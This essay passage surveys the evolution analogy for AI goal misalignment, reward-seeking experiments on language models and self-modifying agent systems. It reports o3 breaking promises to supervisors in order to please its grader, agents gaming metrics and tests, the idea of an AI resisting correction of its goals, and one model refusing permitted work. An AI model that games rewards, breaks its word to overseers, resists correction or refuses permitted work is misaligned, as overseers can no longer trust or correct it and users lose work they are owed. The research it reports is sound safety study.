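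Their descendants mated with local bees and spread through much of South and Central America, reaching Texas in 1990. Newspapers called them killer bees. Once they had escaped, Kerr no longer chose which ones reproduced. Colonies that swarmed often and defended their nests did well, whether or not they suited beekeepers.

Animals can also evolve to be gentler outside a breeding programme. Africanised bees reached Puerto Rico in the 1990s and became much gentler there within a few decades. One suggested reason is that people on the crowded island destroyed the most aggressive colonies. *Shared reproductive disruption* describes a similar theory that people unintentionally made early farm animals tamer by killing dangerous males. In both accounts, people influenced the result but couldn't control when it happened or how far it went.

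Belyaev's team had the control that Kerr lost. The foxes lived in cages, and the team decided every mating. Several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days, but all came back.

Controlling which animals mate can change a trait only if the trait varies genetically. For decades, fur farmers tried to breed foxes that would have young more than once a year, which would have been very profitable, but they always failed. Trut explains that natural selection had left foxes with little or no genetic variation in when they breed. The farmers had as much control over their animals as Belyaev did, but when heritability is close to zero, the response to selection, $h^2S$, is too. Trut's group had a different problem with wild river otters, because only eight of the 50 it caught contributed to the next generation. The project eventually ended.

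The trait also has to show up in something the breeder can observe. Kotrschal knew that he wanted to measure brains, so he could select for a hidden trait by measuring the parents' brains after they had bred. Tryon could not select against hunger or fearlessness, because his score did not distinguish them from learning. Tameness was a good choice in this respect because a fox's reaction to a person is close to what Belyaev wanted, but the test covered only a caged fox's reaction to an experimenter. After Trut took a tame fox named Pushinka to live with her, the fox ran at a night guard and barked like a guard dog, which it had never done before.

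Finally, breeders have usually had time to get rid of their failures. Trut's team could watch each fox for months before deciding whether to breed from it, and because the foxes were caged, those that bit people could do little harm. The experiment used about 45,000 foxes in its first 40 years, and the team sold the pelts of those it rejected to help pay for the rest.

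## Human goals and reproductive success

Belyaev's team bred foxes for tameness, and the foxes came to want something close to what it was selecting for. Human goals are further from what natural selection favours. It has always favoured the genes of those who left the most descendants, but hardly anyone today tries to have as many descendants as possible. People pursue food, sex, status and ideals, and many use contraception. Some AI researchers see this as a warning that a search can produce a capable mind without giving it the goal the search rewarded.

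### The argument from human evolution

Natural selection favours what biologists call inclusive genetic fitness, which includes the genes a person helps to spread through relatives as well as through their own children. A child inherits half of a parent's genes, and a niece shares about a quarter of her aunt's. Helping a sister raise two more daughters therefore adds as much to a woman's fitness as having one more child of her own.

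The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection kept or discarded genes according to their effect on inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The people who resulted mostly don't want inclusive genetic fitness. They want things that tended to go with it where their ancestors lived.
3. When people changed their surroundings, those things stopped going with it so reliably. Contraception, for example, allows sex without children.
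4. AI training also keeps whatever scores well, regardless of what the resulting system wants.
5. Therefore, a trained AI may want things that only happened to go with a high score, and may go on pursuing them when they no longer do.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues give a detailed version in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or designs for ones that do well by an objective represented inside the system. The person who designed the bottle cap was an optimiser, but the cap itself isn't, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

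Gradient descent is an optimiser too, since it searches for good network weights. The network it finds usually isn't an optimiser, but it could be if it learned to make plans and compare them. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". In their account, evolution is an optimiser and the human brains it produced are mesa-optimisers. Most organisms, such as plants, just carry out responses that worked for their ancestors.

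This difference matters most when conditions change. An agent that can plan will find ways to reach its goal that never occurred in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Like the robot that headed for dark patches, it may come to pursue the wrong thing, redness, without losing any reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the agent may use the skills it learned in training to reach the red objects instead of the doors.

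They describe the comparison with evolution as only an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a thing can happen. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, makes a much stronger claim in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He expects training to produce minds that value an odd assortment of things that were merely correlated with a high score and, by default, nothing that people would consider good.

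Soares uses food as an example. Selection gave people a large and complicated set of preferences, even down to liking ice cream frozen but not melted, rather than a taste for whatever food they believe will help their genes spread. He also says that people would not willingly breed away their love of fun to care only about genetic fitness. An AI with the wrong goals might similarly object to having them corrected.

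The human case shows that a search *may* fail in this way. Soares's claim that training will fail by default needs much more support, because it depends on how closely AI training resembles evolution. Most critics disagree with Soares about that resemblance.

### Did evolution train people's values?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. He says evolution shaped the brain's learning rules and reward circuits, and each person then learned their values during their own life. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. When the person dies, nearly all of that learning is lost.

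AI developers, by contrast, normally adjust the weights of one large network directly, so the training signal acts on the same weights that hold any values the network has learned.

Pope therefore rejects the usual comparison between ancestral and modern people, which treats ancient Africa as the training environment and the modern world as the place where the trained system is deployed. A child born today learns from scratch in a world with ice cream and contraception, so Pope argues that ancestral and modern people should be compared as two systems with the same learning rules but different training. It would not be surprising if they turned out differently.

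Pope also offers a different explanation for why human abilities grew so suddenly. Once people could pass on what they had learned, it no longer died with them. Even if only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived as culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The "sharp left turn" of Pope's title is the prediction that AI abilities will leap forward in a similar way while the methods that kept AI under control stop working. Pope thinks AI training has no comparable body of lost learning that could suddenly start to accumulate.

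The objection weakens any direct comparison with how companies train language models, but it doesn't remove the problem. On Pope's own account, evolution produced reward circuits that respond to sugar and pain instead of to the number of one's descendants. The mismatch between what humans find rewarding and reproductive success may therefore have arisen when evolution produced those circuits, before any individual began to learn. Developers also have to choose what to reward, and the software repair program that passed its test by returning an empty list shows that they can choose badly.

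Pope's point makes the analogy stronger for evolved AI, because the AI-generating algorithm Clune proposed searches over systems that themselves learn, much as human evolution did. Pope says that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build a learner whose internal rewards leave out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer search, and never intervene. He considers this an absurd way to build AI, even for someone who cares only about its abilities.

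He has some evidence that such lopsided searches are inefficient. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner learning as on the outer search, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner learning. But someone who wants an open-ended search may accept inefficiency in return for surprising results. They could still avoid the last of Pope's conditions by watching the agents as they learn and stepping in, which never happened under natural selection.

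Pope lists eight methods for aligning AI and eleven recent advances in its abilities, and expects no pair of them to interfere disastrously. This forecast is untested, and he urges others to measure the interference. He is more worried about AI systems that keep revising their own training data, because that could create feedback loops that move them away from human values.

### Can natural selection fail?

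Another objection is that evolution didn't fail, because it has no goals. Fitness describes which genes spread and is not a goal that people were meant to share.

This is true, but the argument requires only a criterion that determines what gets copied. In Ecoffet and colleagues' terms, evolution had explicit incentives and people have agent incentives, and the two differ. Evolution had no ideal objective because nobody was running it, so the human case provides no evidence about whether a designer will reward the right thing.

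Other critics say that evolution succeeded. There are now more than eight billion people, far more than there were 100,000 years ago, so human desires have apparently served reproduction very well.

Population size isn't quite the right measure of reproductive success, because selection acts on differences between individuals. If every couple has twice as many children, nobody's genes become a larger share of the total. Population figures do show that human desires still lead to plenty of children, but people can have children without wanting to spread their genes as such. Steven Byrnes points out that if they did want that, they would be bidding their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

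Selection still acts on humans. If some people want children more than others do, and part of that difference is genetic, the desire should become more common over time. Selection may therefore move a population whose goals have departed from reproductive success back towards it. Similarly, a robot that protects its dust bag at the expense of its score will leave fewer copies.

### Byrnes's designer who left for 100,000 years

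Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like the human brain, thinks each side is partly right. He agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed lessons. He prefers to compare the genome to the code a programmer writes, and a person's lifetime of learning to training.

He therefore replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. She wants people to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them a learning brain and sensible drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, where they do well, and then leaves them alone until today.

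Humans still have their evolved drives, but they have used them to build a world that would have been hard to predict from those drives. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the design of a tattoo. Some take drugs to change their appetite or attention span. Others satisfy their curiosity, which evolved for exploring the countryside, by playing video games indoors.

We can't say whether Ev failed, because many different aims would have led her to make the same people. If future medicine replaced DNA with another molecule, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on exactly what she had wanted. But she would be surprised either way, and Byrnes thinks AI developers might be too.

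Byrnes also sets out the optimists' best argument, which is that it is often easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. He can't make a super-plague, for example, but he knows he is against one. An AI could likewise learn human preferences about things that nobody can do yet, and those preferences could guide it as its abilities grow.

He doubts whether the AI's motivation would survive the AI's own discoveries. People kept generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them, and each round gave them new options. An AI that did this without people involved at every step would also keep changing its own circumstances. Tests on a model with fixed weights can't settle how its goals would hold up through that process.

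Developers have advantages over Ev. They can inspect their systems, supervise them and try to make the desired goal explicit. Ev's people couldn't have wanted genetic fitness as such, because none of them had the concept, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. Byrnes is very uncertain but still leans towards pessimism, partly because there is no historical precedent for making a learned concept into a permanent goal.

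### When a departure is worth having

Ecoffet and colleagues read the same history more favourably. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that evolution's ideal objective was to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentives were survival and reproduction, not intelligence or benefit. On this reading, the best results came when people departed from those incentives.

Reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce. People then used it to ask where their desires came from and whether to follow them, and they built cultures and institutions with aims other than reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues list creativity, love, justice and spiritual experience among what a society devoted purely to reproduction would eliminate as inefficient. They conclude that nearly everything of moral worth depends on people having gone beyond what evolution rewarded.

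Some departures are clearly bad for the people who make them. Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. In these cases, the old desires no longer help people survive, but nobody reflected on them or chose something better.

Even the good departures from reproductive success are good mainly from a human point of view. People judge love and justice to be worth more than extra descendants, but they judge by the values they ended up with. An observer who wanted as many copies of human genes as possible would consider the same history a loss. Some departures also harmed other animals, such as the foxes killed for fur fashions that had little to do with human reproduction.

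An AI's designer is in evolution's position, and the AI is in ours. An AI that outgrew its training and developed its own ideals might be as pleased with them as people are with theirs, but that alone would give the designer no reason to be pleased. The change would help the designer only if it brought the AI closer to what the designer had wanted all along, as when a robot vacuum cleaner comes to aim for clean floors instead of collecting as much dirt as possible.

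Departures from the explicit incentives are therefore more welcome the worse those incentives are. If a search rewards only survival and reproduction, a benevolent agent has to depart from those goals to some extent. Most departures will make matters worse, however, if a designer rewards almost exactly the right thing. Open-ended search tends to be closer to rewarding only survival and reproduction, which is why Ecoffet and colleagues think it is in tension with the usual aim of tying an AI closely to an objective.

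It is also hard to predict where a departure will end, so a designer who approves of the first one may not approve of the next. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that an open-ended system's values emerge from its own dynamics and can keep changing, so guidance that once worked may stop working.

Byrnes mentions that people could live with this by endorsing the process without knowing the outcome. Parents already do this with their children, whose choices they can't predict, but children share most of their parents' social instincts. Byrnes thinks the same attitude could make sense for an AI built with humanlike social and moral drives, but he doubts that current training produces such an AI by default.

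### What training instils in language models

Researchers can now test what trained models pursue instead of relying only on analogies. Many language models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that tries to do what its developers want will usually behave like one that tries to get high scores, because the behaviour developers want usually scores well.

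In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish a model that follows what its grader rewards from one that follows what its developer wants. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

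They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that built up its abilities and included no safety training. Each percentage in the table comes from about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
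| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion did not make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty, however, made it keep its promise nearly every time.

The documents had to give the grader and the developers opposite preferences because, when the researchers described only one party's preference in early experiments, models tended to assume that the others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

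Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During its training, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with someone else's. Its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

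These results support the worry that training can instil the wrong goal, but they don't match the human case very well. People ended up wanting things other than what evolution rewarded, whereas the late version of o3 seems to have moved towards what its training rewarded and away from what its developers wanted. Soares predicted that trained minds would care about odd correlates of the training signal, but this model paid more attention to the source of the signal.

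That may be because the model could understand what a grader is, whereas no early human could understand genetic fitness. But the test doesn't show that the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake. A model might also please its grader to avoid being changed, and Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include both motives.

It is unclear how general the effect is. After researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to cheat on tests, it became much more responsive to the grader, and its average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project, but it counts against assuming that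 all such training makes models seek reward.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a mathematical framework that describes the training pressures on each trait, and the researchers verified the framework on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

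A simplified example shows why. Suppose each exercise multiplies a model's tendency to use any habit that works on it by 1.1. One habit, working out what the grader wants, helps with every exercise but starts out 1,000 times weaker than habits that suit only one kind of task. After 100 exercises of the same kind, both have grown equally and the general habit is still 1,000 times weaker. If the 100 exercises are of ten different kinds, each specialised habit grows by a factor of $1.1^{10}$ and the general one by $1.1^{100}$. The ratio of the general habit to a specialised one is then

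$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{1.1^{100}}{1.1^{10}}=\frac{1.1^{90}}{1000}\approx5.3.$$

The general habit is now about five times as strong as any of the others, although the total amount of training is the same.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate if the training is varied enough. For each tenfold drop in the starting probability, the variety must be multiplied by roughly the same factor for reward-seeking to dominate.

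This supports the part of the evolutionary argument that treats training as selection among traits. It also suggests a problem for open-ended search, which deliberately produces many different tasks. POET's walkers had no concept of being scored, so variety could hardly have made them seek reward. Agents built from language models do have that concept, and a wider range of tasks might strengthen their reward-seeking, the one habit that helps on every task. Nobody has yet shown this in an open-ended search.

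### Teaching goals more directly

Other results are more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older versions of the company's Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

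Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, raising scores on that test but not on separate audits. This is closer to what the evolutionary argument predicts, since the models had learned something that went with a good score but didn't carry over. The other methods support Pope and the optimists because they explained to the models why they should behave as intended, whereas evolution had no way of giving people reasons to want descendants.

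OpenAI researchers had some success by rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The training improved the model's behaviour in areas it hadn't been trained on, and made it harder to persuade the model to play a harmful character. The effects were much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

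But a model that wants to please its grader may also do very well on tests of good behaviour, as Højmark and colleagues point out. Better scores therefore can't show whether these methods changed what a model wants or only what it expects to be rewarded. One way to find out would be to apply the methods, then give the models conflicting documents about the grader and see which ones they follow.

### What a single case can establish

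Human evolution refutes the claim that a search always gives its products the goal it rewards, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often searches fail to do so. If a fraction $p$ of searches fail, a search chosen at random fails with probability $p$. Even if human evolution had been chosen at random, this one failure would therefore be reasonably compatible with any failure rate from about 5% to 100%. It wasn't chosen at random, since people study it because it produced them.

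The human case also had no controls. Early humans lacked the concept of genetic fitness, they learned their values afresh in each generation, nobody supervised them, and they later transformed their own environment. Any one of these factors could explain why people don't pursue fitness, or all of them might have been necessary. Which factors were responsible matters to a designer, who could easily supervise a search but might not be able to stop capable agents from changing their surroundings.

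Experimenters could separate these causes in evolved agents that learn during their lives. They could tell some populations what the search rewards and keep it from others, or supervise the learning in only half of them. They could then move all the agents to a new environment and see which ones still pursue what the search rewarded. With a few dozen populations in each group, they would learn more about the causes of the gap than they can from human history.

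## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Some AI agents now evolve by rewriting their own code. The idea goes back to 2003, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could change any part of itself, but only after proving that the change would help. For real AI systems, such proofs are impossible in practice, because a new testing tool, for instance, might help one agent and confuse another.

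*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested each change instead of requiring proof that it would help. Later systems have let agents change more of the process, but each still has some part that agents can't change. Designers can use those fixed parts to steer the agents.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus a short program that gives it instructions and tools. One tool runs commands. The other views and edits files, but at first it can only replace a whole file at a time. The language model never changes, so only the program around it evolves. Each round has four steps:

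1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents.
2. A second language model reads the record of a coding task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

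The ability to edit code is therefore the one thing a lineage can't lose.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solved and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solved 20% gets about 0.05, so the system picks it a tenth as often. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be picked.

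Weak agents stay in the archive because better agents may descend from them. In the main experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. The lineage that led to EQU in Avida had similar setbacks.

### What the archive and self-modification added

The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming problems. On SWE-bench, which uses problems from real Python projects, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These 2025 scores came from models that are now old, so the comparisons between versions of the system are more useful than the scores. The table gives results on the smaller sets of tasks used during evolution.

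| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Complete system | 50% | 38% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, builds on the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

Removing the archive lowered performance the most, because one bad change then harmed every later agent. Keeping the archive but always choosing the best agent also lowered the score by 8 to 10 points. When the starting agent made all the changes, progress was quick at first and then slowed, so the evolved agents seem to have been better at improving their own code.

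The complete system averaged 40.7% over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps are probably not due to chance. Some of them might be due to higher spending, though, since a run of the complete system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000.

The agents evolved to replace a particular piece of text instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. Some of the improvement carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot, when run with either of two Claude models, scored only about one point higher than the starting agent with the same model.

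In a separate run with a different metric, one variant got a perfect score without solving the problem the metric was meant to measure. This resembles the cases in digital evolution where fitness measures were misread.

### Opening the improvement procedure to change

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems. One of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses parents by how well they and their descendants perform together. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks, but A and its descendants together solve 45%. Agent B solves only 40%, but B and its descendants together solve 55%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. Choosing parents this way might also have saved the less fit but more evolvable lineage in Lenski's experiment.

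The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because its task and its self-improvement are both programming. An agent that became better at writing poetry would be no better at editing its own code. The agents can't change the step that suggests improvements, which was written by people.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed these restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. One does the task, and the other edits the whole program, including itself. The editing part has access to earlier agents and their results, and its initial instruction is only to modify any part of the code.

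The researchers evolved hyperagents for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. The agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and to write a scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practised writing rules that made the robot walk, but in the final test they had to write one that made it raise its body as high as possible. The table shows the median of five runs for each version. The paper scores are shares of correct predictions, and the robot scores measure how well the trained robot did.

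| Version | Papers | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, with the starting agent making every change | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for papers make the gains look larger than they were, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. One hyperagent's notes record a version that accepted 94% of papers and was still right 52% of the time, so about 50% is a fairer baseline than zero for the 71% score. The advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, but the hyperagents needed no hand adaptation.

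A further experiment tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general. The researchers gave evolved hyperagents 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, with the editing part held fixed. The median improvement was zero with the original editing part, 0.62 with only the evolved editing part, and 0.10 with only the evolved task part. The evolved editing parts had acquired a memory of earlier attempts and a way to track scores, though nobody had asked for either.

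This gave the evolved hyperagents a head start, but it is less clear that they would end up further ahead. When the editing parts could also keep changing, evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 after 200 rounds and fresh ones reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that such improvement keeps accelerating.

Hyperagents can't change the language model, the tests, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The researchers kept these fixed partly to stop agents from gaming their evaluation. In other experiments, they let agents change how parents are chosen, and they suggest that future work could let agents change more of the process.

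### Letting the evaluators evolve

Some tasks have no good fixed test. Researchers can use conference decisions to test AI reviewers, for example, but not to test AI systems that write new papers. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) therefore evolved the evaluators along with the agents they evaluate. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

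The search runs in epochs, and during each one a single frozen reviewer scores all the papers that the writing agents produce. Meanwhile, the search evolves other reviewers and tests them on papers with known human decisions. When the epoch ends, a new reviewer replaces the old one only if it matched those decisions better. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers aren't comparable.

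The human decisions limit how far a bad reviewer can take over by luck. If each reviewer's measured accuracy is within $\eta$ of its true accuracy $Q$, the replacement satisfies

$$Q(\text{new})\ge Q(\text{old})-2\eta.$$

For example, if the measurements can be wrong by three percentage points and the old reviewer's true accuracy is 80%, the new reviewer's true accuracy is at least 74%.

The researchers compared this with a version of Hyperagents that chose parents the way the Huxley-Gödel Machine does and kept its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, agents solved 82.1% of unseen tasks when their code reviewers also evolved, against 75.0% with fixed evaluators. On Polyglot, the figures were 71.7% and 69.9%. Programming already has reliable tests, so the evolving reviewers added a second source of guidance.

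The results for writing papers are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best evolved writer, compared with 21.8% from the writer with fixed evaluation. But one of the four had evolved in the same system, and the strictest accepted only 5% of the evolved writer's papers and 1% of the other's. No humans reviewed the papers. For mathematical proofs, the best evolved agent had a higher average grade than a human-designed system, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers left out their own evolved grader.

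Evolving the evaluators also helped to correct a bias. A reviewer evolved with fixed evaluation accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still matched 80% of the human decisions. But equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, which the experiment doesn't establish.

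| System | What evolution can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working methods | The language model, the step that suggests changes, the choice of parents and the tests |
| Hyperagents | Also the procedure for making improvements | The language model, the choice of parents and the tests |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Also the evaluators | The language model, the human decisions or other ground truth, and the rules for scoring and replacing evaluators |

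The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a compromise between a fixed score and no score at all. But its ground truth covers only what people have already judged, so a reviewer that agrees with people about ordinary papers may still misjudge an unfamiliar kind of paper if the writers start producing one.

### When old scores keep unsafe programs running

An agent can also become unsafe because the world changes after its tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using programs that must check for permission before acting. The tasks included opening files, using tools and acting on a user's consent. Each program started out correct but slow or clumsy, and language models repeatedly edited it to make it more efficient or easier to maintain.

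One common shortcut was to save the fact that permission had been granted and check again only when the user's access token changed. This passed all the original tests. The experimenters then added a rule that let someone else withdraw the permission without changing the token. The program with the shortcut kept acting without permission, while the original program was still correct because it checked every time.

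The researchers followed 72 programs through repeated editing by three language models, 24 per model. After four rounds they changed the rule. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 were unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

In another 48 histories, the researchers used the archive and selection code of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, OpenEvolve. Each program kept the score it had earned under the old rule. The unsafe programs had excellent old scores, so in 22 of the 48 histories the system kept selecting one until the experiment ended, which took up to 100 rounds. All 22 of those archives also contained a correct program.

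Retesting the programs and updating their scores fixed this on the main tests, leaving no unsafe program in any of the 48 histories. On combinations of events that the main tests didn't include, 3 of the 48 were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the system kept the old scores.

In the 72 histories, retesting only the parents of new programs left 22 unsafe programs running at the end, the same number as with no retesting. Retesting the programs that were about to run left none, at least on the main tests. The archive can therefore keep unsafe programs as stepping stones, as long as the system doesn't also run them on real tasks.

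Detecting a failure doesn't end it either. Some systems keep the current program whenever every proposed replacement fails its tests, even if the current program has failed too. When the researchers compared this with going back to the correct original, keeping the current program never restored safety and going back always did. Going back works only if the original still passes, so the system has to retest it too. If nothing passes, the safest choice is to stop until something does.

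It also mattered which program was edited next. Starting from 42 failed programs, the researchers had language models spend six rounds trying to repair either the failed program or the original. Fourteen were still unsafe after the models edited the failed program, compared with only one after they edited the original. The advantage of editing the original varied by model, and one model repaired its programs either way. The failed programs resemble the robot vacuum cleaner whose navigation depends on dark patches, because later work may rest on an assumption that is no longer true. A designer who has kept the original can return to a version that doesn't depend on that assumption.

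Some improvements were possible without sacrificing safety. In a separate set of trials, programs that always had to pass the full tests were correct in the end and cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. But these were small programs with clear rules, and the researchers assumed that the tests were right.

### How scores can rise while performance falls

Even a test that never goes out of date can miss gradual losses. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent has six tasks. The test counts only those it finishes within a time limit, while the true score counts every task it eventually gets right. Each new version does one more task quickly but can no longer do another.

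| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The automatic check approves all three updates because each one raises the measured score, even though together they remove half of what the agent could do. More generally, with $2k$ tasks, the measured score after $i$ updates is $i$ and the true score is $2k-i$. This can happen without any version cheating or having information about the time limit.

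Moser and colleagues also proved that no automatic check can be perfect if agents may run for any length of time. Suppose a proposed update contains a copy of the check and runs it on itself. If the update then performs badly when the check approves it and well when the check rejects it, the check is wrong either way. Making the check's decisions partly random or hiding the check from the agent doesn't solve the problem, though hiding it makes it harder to exploit.

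A check can be exactly right about the measured score if there is a time limit and a finite list of proposals, because the update then doesn't have time to run the check on itself. The six-task example shows why this isn't enough. The researchers suggest occasionally retesting the agent with a longer time limit, which would reveal the missing abilities.

The example shows that a true score can fall in this way, but not how often it will. If the test is reasonably good, a better measured score usually goes with a better true score. Still, the example shows why judging an agent only against the previous version is risky. Comparing version 3 with version 0 under a longer time limit would immediately reveal that the agent had become worse.

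### Three speeds of evolution

The faster the agents evolve, the less time people have to notice such errors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) compares three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. In each generation, every individual chooses between two actions, only one of which allows it to reproduce. The right action is the same for everyone.

Suppose action A is right in 80% of generations. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its members choose A. It would die out the first time B was right if all of them chose A. If the right action is A with probability $p$ and a fraction $f$ of the lineage chooses it, the growth lost per generation is

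$$R_p(f)=p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

With $p=0.8$, a lineage in which half the members choose A loses about 0.19, so it typically grows 18% less per generation than the best lineage. If 65% choose A, the loss is about 0.05. Halving the distance to the best behaviour removes roughly three-quarters of the loss.

In Darwinian evolution, individuals inherit a fixed tendency, and selection makes the better tendencies more common. This can take arbitrarily long if the best tendency is rare at the start. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals decide how many variants of themselves to produce, then test the variants and keep the best.

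If learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution the slowest. Trying more variants always speeds it up, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain in speed from trying $n$ variants is roughly proportional to $\ln n$, so going from 10 variants to 100 doubles the gain. On hard problems the gain approaches a ceiling.

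By this definition, the Darwin Gödel Machine is only partly agent-directed. Its agents write their own changes and pass them on to their descendants, but people decide how much searching to do. An agent that controlled its own search could try more variants whenever doing so took little compute.

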